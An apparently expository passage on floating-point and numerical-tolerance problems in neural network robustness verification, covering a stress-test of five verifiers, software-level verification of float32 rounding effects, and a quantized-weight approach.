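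Numerical tolerances can also make a verifier report a robust network as not robust. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) ran five verifiers on 225 problems constructed to be robust. Marabou wrongly reported five of the problems as not robust, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. Many of the errors came from numerical tolerances, for example when the radius was 99.9% of the largest safe one. A numerical solver had computed that largest radius, so the labels on the hardest problems also depend on the solver's tolerance. In separate tests, they found a verifier that wrongly reported networks as robust, but the cause was a logic error that the verifier's developers have since fixed.

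Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. This can reveal errors that don't appear in a mathematical description of the network. For example, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that the SoftSign activation function, which never decreases in exact arithmetic, sometimes decreases in float32. A verifier that evaluates it only at the ends of a range could therefore miss its true minimum. General software verifiers can model such details, but they do not scale well to large networks.

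Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough compared with the possible rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest allowed value removes the error completely. The deployed network then matches the verified one exactly, but the network must be trained under this restriction.
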